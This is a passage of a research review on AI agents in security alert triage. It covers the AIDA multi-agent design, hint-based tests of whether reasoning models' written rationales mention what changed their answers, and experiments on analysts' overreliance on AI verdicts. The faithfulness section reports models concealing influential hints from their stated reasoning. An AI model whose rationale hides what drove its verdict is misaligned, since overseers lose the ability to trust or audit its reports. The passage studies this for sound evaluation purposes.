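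Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, 74 of them without the model seeing any new record. The model had usually reinterpreted what it had already seen. A model's statement that it reviewed its own verdict is therefore no reason to check that verdict less carefully.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, that gives the review to separate agents:

1. The Strategist decides what to search for. Ordinary software runs each search and writes the result to a permanent record, the ledger.
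2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary checks the cited facts against the ledger and looks for contradictions and missing evidence. It can't see the Strategist's reasoning.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge. It decides the alert or asks for another round of searches, with stronger evidence required for dismissal than for escalation.

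On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five approaches. Most of the extra work was worthwhile, since 218 of the 230 alerts it sent were attacks. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, while the cheapest of the five approaches cost less than two cents.

The challenge and judgment steps do not explain the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time correctly closing a benign alert that the Strategist would have escalated. In a separate test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, the Strategist alone and the full system each missed four attacks, but the full system raised one false alarm compared with the Strategist's five.

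The improvement in catching attacks more likely came from how the Strategist investigates. The Strategist is told that an empty search doesn't make an alert benign, and that the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. At least one search came back empty in only ten of AIDA's 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other approaches.

The test set was also less varied than its size suggests. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, whereas AIDA missed seven attacks and raised twelve false alarms. Nobody could have chosen that policy without knowing the labels, but its results show that the alerts were easy to separate by type.

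In a second recorded attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web path that occurred only once, so it found only the original alert. All three agents agreed to close it, as even an independent reviewer can't recognise an attack without the relevant records.

Each of AIDA's three reasoning agents also gives a confidence value, but Tsegai and colleagues don't test whether these values match how often the agents are right. They report that the Adversary rated its challenge at 0.8 or more in all 31 cases that the Judge overturned, and at 0.2 or less in every other case. The 19 remaining errors were all in the low-rated cases, so an analyst who used the Adversary's rating to choose which verdicts to check would have had no reason to check any of them.

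### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

ALERT-BENCH shows which records an agent retrieved, but not whether its justification reflects what produced the verdict. Researchers usually test this kind of faithfulness by giving a model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model gives that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

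*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested two reasoning models. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer by the model, and a leaked answer key. The models mentioned influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They mentioned the supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%), followed by the professor's opinion (53.9%). The rates also depend on who or what decides whether a passage mentions a hint. Three automatic methods gave overall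 rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

A triage analyst may see only a reasoning model's short final summary, without the working that came before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) analyzed 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. It searched the working and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of responses |
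|---|---|
| working and answer | 32.4% |
| working only | 55.4% |
| answer only | 0.5% |
| neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of mentioning hints in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9%. But in 92.5% of its responses here, hint-related words appeared in the reasoning and not in the answer. Good reasoning logs therefore don't guarantee an informative summary.

The 55.4% figure is approximate. The search terms included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can occur without referring to a hint. The working usually runs to thousands of tokens, so it is more likely than a brief answer to contain these words by chance. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, including any that the model would have given without the hint.

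Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. Written reasoning compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it must omit some of it. They argue that reasoning that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete, and that the factors it does mention may still have influenced the answer.

They tested this on three small models. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would mean the written reasoning had influenced it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Many explanations therefore affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

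Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, sampling more responses hardly raised the chance of a mention. Even the 90% figure could reflect a low chance per response. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but an analyst normally reads only one.

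Their distinction between unfaithful and merely incomplete rationales matters for judging what a model's reasoning is worth in general, but it matters less to the analyst with the backup alert, who can't discount the colleague's note if the rationale leaves it out.

All these experiments used general knowledge and exam questions, so their rates can't be applied to triage. But alerts also contain many possible hints, including severity labels, earlier analysts' notes and text from attackers. A SOC can test its own agent by rerunning past alerts with one of these hints removed. It can then count how often the verdict changes and, when it does, how often the original rationale mentioned the removed hint.

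Training a model to write short, relevant explanations doesn't ensure that they reflect the evidence behind its verdicts either. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives three to five bullet points with each verdict. To make the training examples, a model explains an alert's classification in 10 to 15 steps. A program then estimates how strongly each step affects the probability of the correct label, and keeps the steps with the most effect for their length. The triage model learns to write similar bullets, which analysts can read quickly. But the program selects steps by their effect on the model used for scoring, so the triage model could learn to write such bullets while basing its verdicts on something else.

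### Checking a rationale that isn't faithful

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful if it lets a person verify the answer, so an analyst handling a single alert may not need to know what produced the verdict. Suppose the rationale for the backup alert had cited a contract showing that the outside address belongs to the company's backup provider, and a job log showing that the scheduled backup sent the 40 gigabytes there. The analyst could confirm both and close the alert, even if the colleague's note had produced the verdict. AIDA's Adversary works in a similar way. In the email case, it rejected the Strategist's conclusion from the records, without seeing the reasoning behind it.

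Such a check tests whether the stated facts are true and support the verdict. It can't show whether the agent searched enough, because a rationale needn't mention searches the agent never made. Judging that requires a record of every query, written by the software that runs the searches so that it doesn't depend on the model's account of its own work. AIDA's ledger records which operation produced each result, and distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. A record that included time windows would let an analyst reviewing the backup alert see at once that the malware search had covered only ten minutes. Tsegai and colleagues leave open whether analysts would use the ledger this way.

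Faithfulness matters more when the same hidden influence affects many alerts. An analyst who checks the backup transfer can correct that verdict without learning that the agent defers to colleagues' notes. The agent would then keep making the same mistake on other alerts, including those it closes before an analyst sees them.

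## Experiments on how confidence and explanations change people's reliance

A reader may still accept wrong verdicts even if the confidence score is well calibrated and the rationale is accurate. Researchers have mostly tested this with members of the public, who answered trivia questions, judged loans or compared meals with an AI's help. They know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can measure overreliance directly. Many also ask participants how much they trust the AI, but these ratings often don't match the participants' behavior.

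### What readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, rated 40 answers each. For each one, they saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The team measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to the participants.

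With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. Readers also overestimated how likely the multiple-choice answers were to be correct. On the trivia questions, their calibration was nearly as good as the model's, but they were just as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

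In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Readers became more confident as the explanations got longer, but they didn't become better at spotting errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version. An analyst may find a verdict more convincing because its summary is longer, even if the extra sentences don't help reveal a mistake.

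The same explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. Each cell in the table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), followed by the AUROC.

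| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.14 / 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.15 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.65 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

Matching the wording improved both measures for all three models. The gains in the table are somewhat inflated because the team chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on these same ratings. The GPT-3.5 figures were 0.20 and 0.65 when averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations.

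However, better estimates didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they rarely knew a better one, whereas an analyst who learns that a verdict is doubtful can check the logs.

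Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it give false reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. In a further experiment with 81 people, the model instead rewrote its ordinary explanation in a more or less certain tone. Matching that tone to the model's confidence gave similar improvements, so a system can convey doubt without inventing arguments against its own answer.

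Other experiments have inserted hedges into answers or highlighted uncertain passages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) summarise the results as mixed in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, since some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on the right answers and others did not. A position paper by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cites a 2024 experiment on first-person expressions of uncertainty as evidence that such cues affect overreliance.

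### Whether people notice a miscalibrated score

A confidence score beside each answer could help people judge what they can't judge from the explanation, but only if they use the score and notice when it is unreliable. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with two tasks in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* In one, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. After each of 20 cases, participants learned the outcome and rated their trust in the system.

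Different groups saw different versions of the score. The neural network's raw scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, and calibration reduced both to below 0.01. Calibration had no significant effect on trust, and people's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the raw ones.

Nizri and colleagues then deliberately distorted the calibrated scores. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. It describes the probability w that a person perceives when the displayed probability is p:

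w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value used in the experiment, a displayed 90% feels like 79%, and 10% like 17%. The team compensated by displaying more extreme numbers, showing a probability of about 80% as 90%. Decisions then followed the scores significantly more closely in both tasks, but people didn't report more trust.

The distortion increased reliance, but the paper doesn't report whether it improved decisions. It would also be risky in triage, where about 20% of the benign verdicts shown with 90% confidence would be wrong.

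Another group saw confidence scores similar to the distorted ones, but with random outcomes. These participants gave the lowest trust ratings, and their decisions followed the scores less closely than those of the group with real outcomes. So people noticed when the scores were worthless, but didn't react when they were off by nine points on average. Twenty cases are too few to detect an error of that size. If a system always states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time, a user sees about 16 correct predictions out of 20 instead of 18.

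The errors in triage can be larger. In Canale's simulation, flash-lite's most confident benign verdicts were 69% accurate, so about 14 out of 20 would be correct. An analyst might notice that, but only after learning the outcomes.

Earlier experiments also suggest that a confidence score alone has a limited effect. As Nizri and colleagues summarise them, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that scores helped people adjust their trust to the AI's performance but didn't improve joint decisions unless the person also had knowledge the AI lacked. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on how well people adjusted their trust. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that an AI's overall accuracy, both advertised and observed, affected trust much more than the confidence of each prediction.

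Some results are more favourable. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that medical AI improved diagnostic accuracy more when it displayed its confidence, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on when people delegate questions to an AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people made better final decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence could help if people would otherwise ignore good advice, but it would make decisions worse where people already accept too many wrong answers.

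### How trust and self-confidence affect the use of a score

People's existing opinion of an AI also affects how they interpret its confidence score. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied this with laypeople who answered school science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants made a first decision, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

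The doctors' AI was a simulation whose confidence was calibrated by design. Its diagnoses were right about 71% of the time, and the doctors alone were right 74% of the time. The researchers measured reliance only in cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's:

| Doctor's trust before the case | Result |
|---|---|
| High | accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses |
| Lower | accepted 8% of the AI's wrong diagnoses |
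| Low | rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses |
| Higher | rejected 40% of the AI's correct diagnoses |

Doctors saw a calibrated score beside every diagnosis, but they still relied on the AI too much when their trust was high and too little when it was low. This is a correlation, because the researchers measured trust and didn't assign it. Doctors who trusted the AI more may have differed in other ways, such as being less sure of their own diagnoses.

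Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the explanations according to how much participants trusted the system. The system gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance.

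These results are among the clearest in favour of explanations, but they depended on showing people arguments against the answer when they were most likely to accept it unchecked. An ordinary triage rationale always argues for the verdict. The method also relied on people reporting their trust after every case. The researchers tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, but the estimates weren't accurate enough to identify when trust was high or low.

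A displayed score can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants' self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. Whether this helped depended on where each person started:

| | The AI is more confident than the person | The AI is less confident than the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person is overconfident | calibration gets worse | calibration gets better |
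| The person is underconfident | calibration gets better | calibration gets worse |

An overconfident analyst could therefore become even less well calibrated by working with an agent that always states a confidence of 0.9. A SOC that combines the agent's score with the analyst's own confidence should record the analyst's judgement before showing the score.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

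Kim and colleagues tested explanations with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, they saw an answer from a fictional language model, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers. The sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the team found them real, relevant and mostly accurate.

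| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only the answer, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The questions had surprising answers, and the team had chosen those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly.

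Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost equally, at 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also reduced interest in asking follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, 65% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw no explanation, compared with 28% if they saw one.

Showing participants sources alone increased their acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced their acceptance of wrong ones by 10, as a useful rationale should. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by another 6.5 points, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, reversing most of that reduction.

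Participants opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly more often than those who didn't (37% versus 24%), but most still gave the wrong answer. Participants chose whether to open a source, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect who was more careful.

Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, even though they could have refuted them from the explanation alone, and 83% of those with consistent explanations. The lower rate is encouraging, but the contradictions occurred naturally in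 only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers, so the difference could partly reflect those three questions.

The team also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them treated its explanations, at least in part, as accounts of how it had reached its answers. The experiments on faithfulness contradict this belief. An analyst who holds it may take a list of sensible checks in a rationale as proof that the agent performed them.

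### Confidence levels and text explanations in the same task

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared a displayed confidence level with a text explanation on the same task. Its 108 participants chose which of two meals was better for a person with diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they first chose alone, then saw the AI's choice, and then saw additional help. There were six kinds of help, each shown to a separate group of 18 people.

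When the AI's choice was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 42% before they saw it to 26% afterwards. When it was right, their accuracy rose from 71% to 80%. Across all cases, their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, well below the 77.5% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

Text explanations of the AI's reasoning made no significant difference to how well people distinguished its right suggestions from its wrong ones, but they raised participants' average rating of the system's reliability from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 7. When the system showed confidence levels, participants followed right suggestions more and wrong ones less, while their reported trust fell slightly but not significantly. A team that chose between the two displays by asking users about reliability or trust would probably pick the explanations, even though the confidence levels helped users more.

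Two problems weaken these conclusions. With groups of 18, the experiment could detect only large effects, so it may have missed an effect of text explanations. The paper's abstract also lists text explanations among the displays that improved accuracy, while its detailed results appear to show no such improvement (p = 0.67).

The third problem is that the confidence display may have hinted at the correct answer. It showed the AI's stated confidence and an estimate of how likely the participant was to choose correctly. A language model produced that estimate from the participant's earlier choices, but its prompt also contained the correct answer to the current question. With only two meals to choose from, participants could take a low estimate as a sign to switch. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information that no SOC would have for a live alert.

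### Why the results differ

Researchers disagreed about explanations before these experiments. Kim and colleagues list Bansal and colleagues (2021) among several teams that found explanations made people more likely to follow an AI even when it was wrong. Si and colleagues found the same with explanations written by a language model, and also found that contradictions could reduce overreliance. They used a fact-checking task with 16 people per condition. Kim and colleagues confirmed both results in their larger experiment.

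Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose argument about the effort of checking appeared earlier, provide the main evidence that explanations can help. *AI, Take the Wheel* summarises their maze experiments as showing that explanations help when they reveal where and why the AI might fail. This is compatible with the results of Si and Kim. People can spot an error when an explanation draws a route through a wall or gives a population figure that contradicts the claim beside it, but a fluent paragraph with no such flaw gives them no sign that the AI is wrong.

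Whether people can use such a clue depends partly on what they know. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people couldn't answer, and participants in the exam-question experiments rarely had a better answer than the model's. People who know so little about a question have to judge an answer by features such as length and fluency. In the meal task, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, so a sign that the AI was unsure gave them a reason to keep their own choice.

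Participants who opened a source also took longer, spending an average of 2.1 minutes on the question compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't. They earned the same fixed payment either way, so most had little reason to spend the extra minute. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier models in which people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing how likely the AI is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Confidence scores and explanations mainly affect the first of these, and the same display can have a different effect when the other two change.

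The experiments vary the stakes only slightly. Loan officers in the experiment by Nizri and colleagues could gain or lose up to 10 cents per case, and the doctors earned 10 cents for each correct final decision. A missed intrusion costs far more, which should make analysts more willing to check. But when the queue of alerts is long, each check delays the next one, which may make them less willing.

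There is little evidence on whether expertise helps, and no experiment here compared experts and laypeople on the same cases. People who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it, and participants familiar with diabetes weren't significantly more accurate in choosing meals. Both studies relied on self-ratings, which may not reflect real skill. The doctors had real training, but their reliance still varied with their trust in the AI, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the problem.

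### What carries over to security analysts

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a SOC would accept from a triage agent. It was wrong half the time in the experiment with sources, and between 23% and 50% of the time in the other experiments where people judged a model's answers or advice. Researchers need many errors to measure overreliance with a few hundred people, but a display that works best when half the answers are wrong may not work best when errors are rare.

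For example, suppose an agent returns 1,000 benign verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and analysts accept right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as Kim and colleagues' participants did. Rejecting a right verdict causes a false alarm, and accepting a wrong one causes a missed attack.

| Shown with the verdict | False alarms | Missed attacks | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 295 | 78 | 627 |
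| Explanation | 196 | 83 | 721 |
| Sources | 239 | 68 | 692 |
| Explanation and sources | 181 | 77 | 742 |

When half the answers were wrong, participants made more correct decisions with sources alone than with explanations alone. Here explanations alone lead to more correct decisions, because most verdicts are right and explanations make people more willing to accept them. Yet sources alone would prevent about 15 more misses than explanations alone, while causing 43 more false alarms, so they would be better for any team that considers a missed attack more than about three times as harmful as a false alarm. Sources alone would be better than showing both sources and explanations if a miss is more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm.

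The actual rates would probably change too. Yu and colleagues (2019), whose work Nizri and colleagues summarise, found that people's trust grew over a series of decisions when a system was right at least 70% of the time and fell when it was less accurate. Analysts who see verdicts that are mostly correct for months may therefore accept more wrong ones than participants did after eight questions. The experiment with sources lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for such habits to form.

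Analysts also have advantages that these participants lacked. They know their organization's systems, and checking verdicts is part of their job. They can search logs when an explanation seems doubtful, whereas a participant in a trivia experiment may have only three links to check, or none. This could make analysts better at using a low confidence score, since they can investigate the verdict that received it.

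Analysts have less opportunity to learn from their mistakes, though. Participants in the loan, rain and diagnosis experiments learned the correct answer after every case, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. None of these experiments included an adversary. The wrong answers came from models' mistakes, researchers' instructions or chance.

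## Experiments with security analysts

Security analysts know what a phishing page looks like and can open an email's full text, so they might catch wrong verdicts that members of the public would accept. Bono tested this with 167 professional analysts in the trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. Of the experiments with analysts described here, only this trial has published figures for how often participants accepted right and wrong verdicts.

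### How the phishing trial worked

The trial used 93 emails, picked at random from those Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had labelled all 93 correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts to test whether analysts would catch them. He reversed the verdict on ten malicious emails and five harmless ones, and gave each a rationale that suited the email's content. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, for example, he used the agent's rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also made sure that no detail in a substituted rationale obviously conflicted with the email.

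Each analyst judged 25 emails one at a time and couldn't go back. The agent's verdict was right for four malicious and 19 harmless emails. The other two emails had planted wrong verdicts, with a malicious email labeled benign and a harmless one labeled malicious. Each email came with a folder of screenshots, message text, links and cleaned attachments.

Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

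- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of an agent.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on the task screen and could open its rationale, a text file in the folder. The five emails with malicious verdicts came first.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts or rationales, and didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

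He told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct. These rates matched their queue, where four of the five malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 benign ones were right.

The rationales were short paragraphs. One for a harmless newsletter reported "no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware" and mentioned the sender's domain, the branding and the unsubscribe options. A good imitation of a newsletter would have the same branding and an unsubscribe link, so most of this rationale wouldn't help an analyst notice a wrong verdict.

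### More agreement, but no better at finding errors

The table shows how often analysts gave an email the same label as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's label, so its figures show how often analysts would have agreed anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right | 88% | 82% | 0.37 |
| Malicious, wrong (planted) | 54% | 48% | 0.57 |
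| Benign, right | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Benign, wrong (planted) | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Analysts who could see the agent's output missed 46% of the attacks with a planted benign verdict, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst had one such email, so these rates correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. These emails were no harder to catch than the other malicious ones, since the control group missed 18% of those.

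The aware group also agreed with more of the correct benign verdicts, but after seeing the agent's output they were no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The control group agreed with 65% of the correct benign verdicts and 17% of the wrong ones, a gap of 48 percentage points. In the aware group, the gap was 40 points. For malicious verdicts, it was 34 points in both groups.

The accurate figure of 95% didn't prevent the extra misses, because it applied equally to all 20 benign verdicts and couldn't show which one was wrong. It may even have contributed to them. One in five of all the emails was malicious, but only one in 20 of those with a benign verdict, so a benign verdict lowers the odds of an attack from 1:4 to 1:19. An analyst who takes this into account needs evidence almost five times as strong from the email itself before calling it malicious. Some of the extra misses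 may therefore have been reasonable decisions that turned out to be wrong.

### When the extra misses are worth it

Whether the aware group did better overall depends on how much harm a missed attack causes. The calculations below use Bono's percentages, but he does not report the results himself.

For 19 right benign verdicts and one wrong one, showing the agent's output led analysts to judge about 4 more harmless emails correctly (19 × 0.21) and miss 0.29 more attacks. Dividing 4 by 0.29 gives about 14, so showing the output is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. With groups of this size, the true increase in misses could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points, which would put this limit between about 33 and 9 times.

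A SOC could also close all the benign verdicts without any review, which is what Microsoft's product does:

| What happens to the 20 emails with benign verdicts | Attacks missed | False alarms | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software closes them | 1 | 0 | less than 5 false alarms |
| Analysts review them and see the agent's output | 0.46 | 2.7 | 5 to 14 false alarms |
| Analysts review them without the agent's output | 0.17 | 6.7 | more than 14 false alarms |

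These limits leave out the analysts' time. Including it would make closing the emails automatically look somewhat better. The limits also depend on the agent's accuracy. If one benign verdict in 100 were wrong and analysts behaved the same way, showing the output would be worthwhile as long as a miss was less than about 72 times as bad as a false alarm.

Bono's payment rule made the loss from a miss smaller than all of these limits. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Accepting a benign verdict unread earned 0.95 points on average, while calling the email malicious earned 0.20. An analyst who accepted all 25 verdicts unread would have scored 35 of the 40 possible points. Calculated from their percentages, the aware group scored about 33 points and the control group about 29. Analysts who saw the agent's output did better than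 those who didn't, but worse than the agent alone.

Bono ranked the analysts by speed and by accuracy and paid them according to the product of the two ranks, so the fastest way to a good score was to accept the verdicts. Analysts in a working SOC have more at stake and might check benign verdicts more carefully.

### Did analysts rubber-stamp the malicious verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. This is literally true, since the aware group rejected 46% of the planted ones. Analysts in a working SOC also overruled such verdicts in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). They closed seven alerts as benign that their AI assistant had called malicious, although the assistant had clearly erred on only one of them.

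But by the same standard, analysts didn't rubber-stamp the benign verdicts either, since they rejected 54% of the planted ones. The two cases differ in how they compare with the control group, and that comparison is weak for malicious verdicts because it rests on one decision per analyst and only five emails. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, so the agent's output could have increased acceptance of wrong malicious verdicts almost as much as it did for benign ones. The control group also found these five emails more suspicious than the other harmless ones, calling 48% of them malicious compared with 35% of the others.

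Bono's other evidence is that the aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did. His table gives times of 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 seconds per harmless one, but these figures only make sense as minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each add up to 50 minutes, close to the table's total of 50.5 for the whole set.

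The order of the emails is a more serious problem. Four of the aware group's five malicious emails were among the first five they saw, when they were still getting used to the task, while the control group's were scattered through the queue. The aware group may have spent longer on malicious emails partly because most of them came early. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, so its times would show how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't publish them.

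### Whether benign verdicts need a review

Bono also concludes that having analysts review emails the agent has found harmless brings little benefit, because they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's output still caught 54% of the planted errors, while closing the emails automatically would catch none.

Reviewing 20 benign verdicts took the aware group about 36 minutes, so they spent a little over an hour for each attack they caught. If only one benign verdict in 200 were wrong, catching each attack would take about 11 hours. The case for automatic closing is therefore strong when the agent is very accurate and a miss does limited damage. Analysts' readiness to agree with the agent isn't enough to justify automatic closing.

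That readiness could equally be a reason to hide the agent's output. Analysts who never saw the output recognised 83% of the malicious emails that had been given planted benign verdicts. People rechecking a sample of a SOC's closed alerts will probably find more of the agent's mistakes if they can't see its verdict and rationale.

Bono reports no loss of protection from automatic closing, even with an agent that catches only 80% of malicious emails. With such an agent, analysts who reviewed only the malicious verdicts would catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjustment for analysts' experience, the difference was 4 percentage points and not significant (p = 0.50). Bono's paper begins by asking whether the share of attacks caught stays within a narrow range, such as 3 points, of what analysts achieve manually, and a non-significant drop of 4 points doesn't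 establish that it does.

### What the trial cannot separate

Unlike the control group, the aware group saw the verdict and the overall accuracy rates, could open the rationale, and had the emails in a different order. Any of these differences could have caused the extra misses. The order alone might have done so, because 19 of the last 20 emails in the queue were harmless, and an analyst who has just seen a dozen harmless emails may expect the next one to be harmless too.

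The blind group was meant to isolate the effect of the order, but Bono uses it only to explain gains in productivity. He estimates that if software closes the emails with benign verdicts, analysts in the aware group find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. He attributes 83% of this gain to leaving out these emails and 17% to analysts' use of the verdicts and explanations. He doesn't publish the blind group's error rates for each kind of email, which would show how many of the extra misses remain when the order is the same.

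The trial also gives little evidence about rationales. The verdict was on the main screen, while the rationale was one of several files in a folder, and some analysts may never have opened it. Individual emails had no confidence score, so the trial didn't test whether a lower score on the planted errors would have helped analysts. The errors were artificial, and a real agent might have written a less convincing rationale for a malicious email than one taken from a genuine message.

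Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but he publishes the unfavourable result on benign verdicts as well as the favourable results. The unfavourable result is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Comparing confidence with rationales

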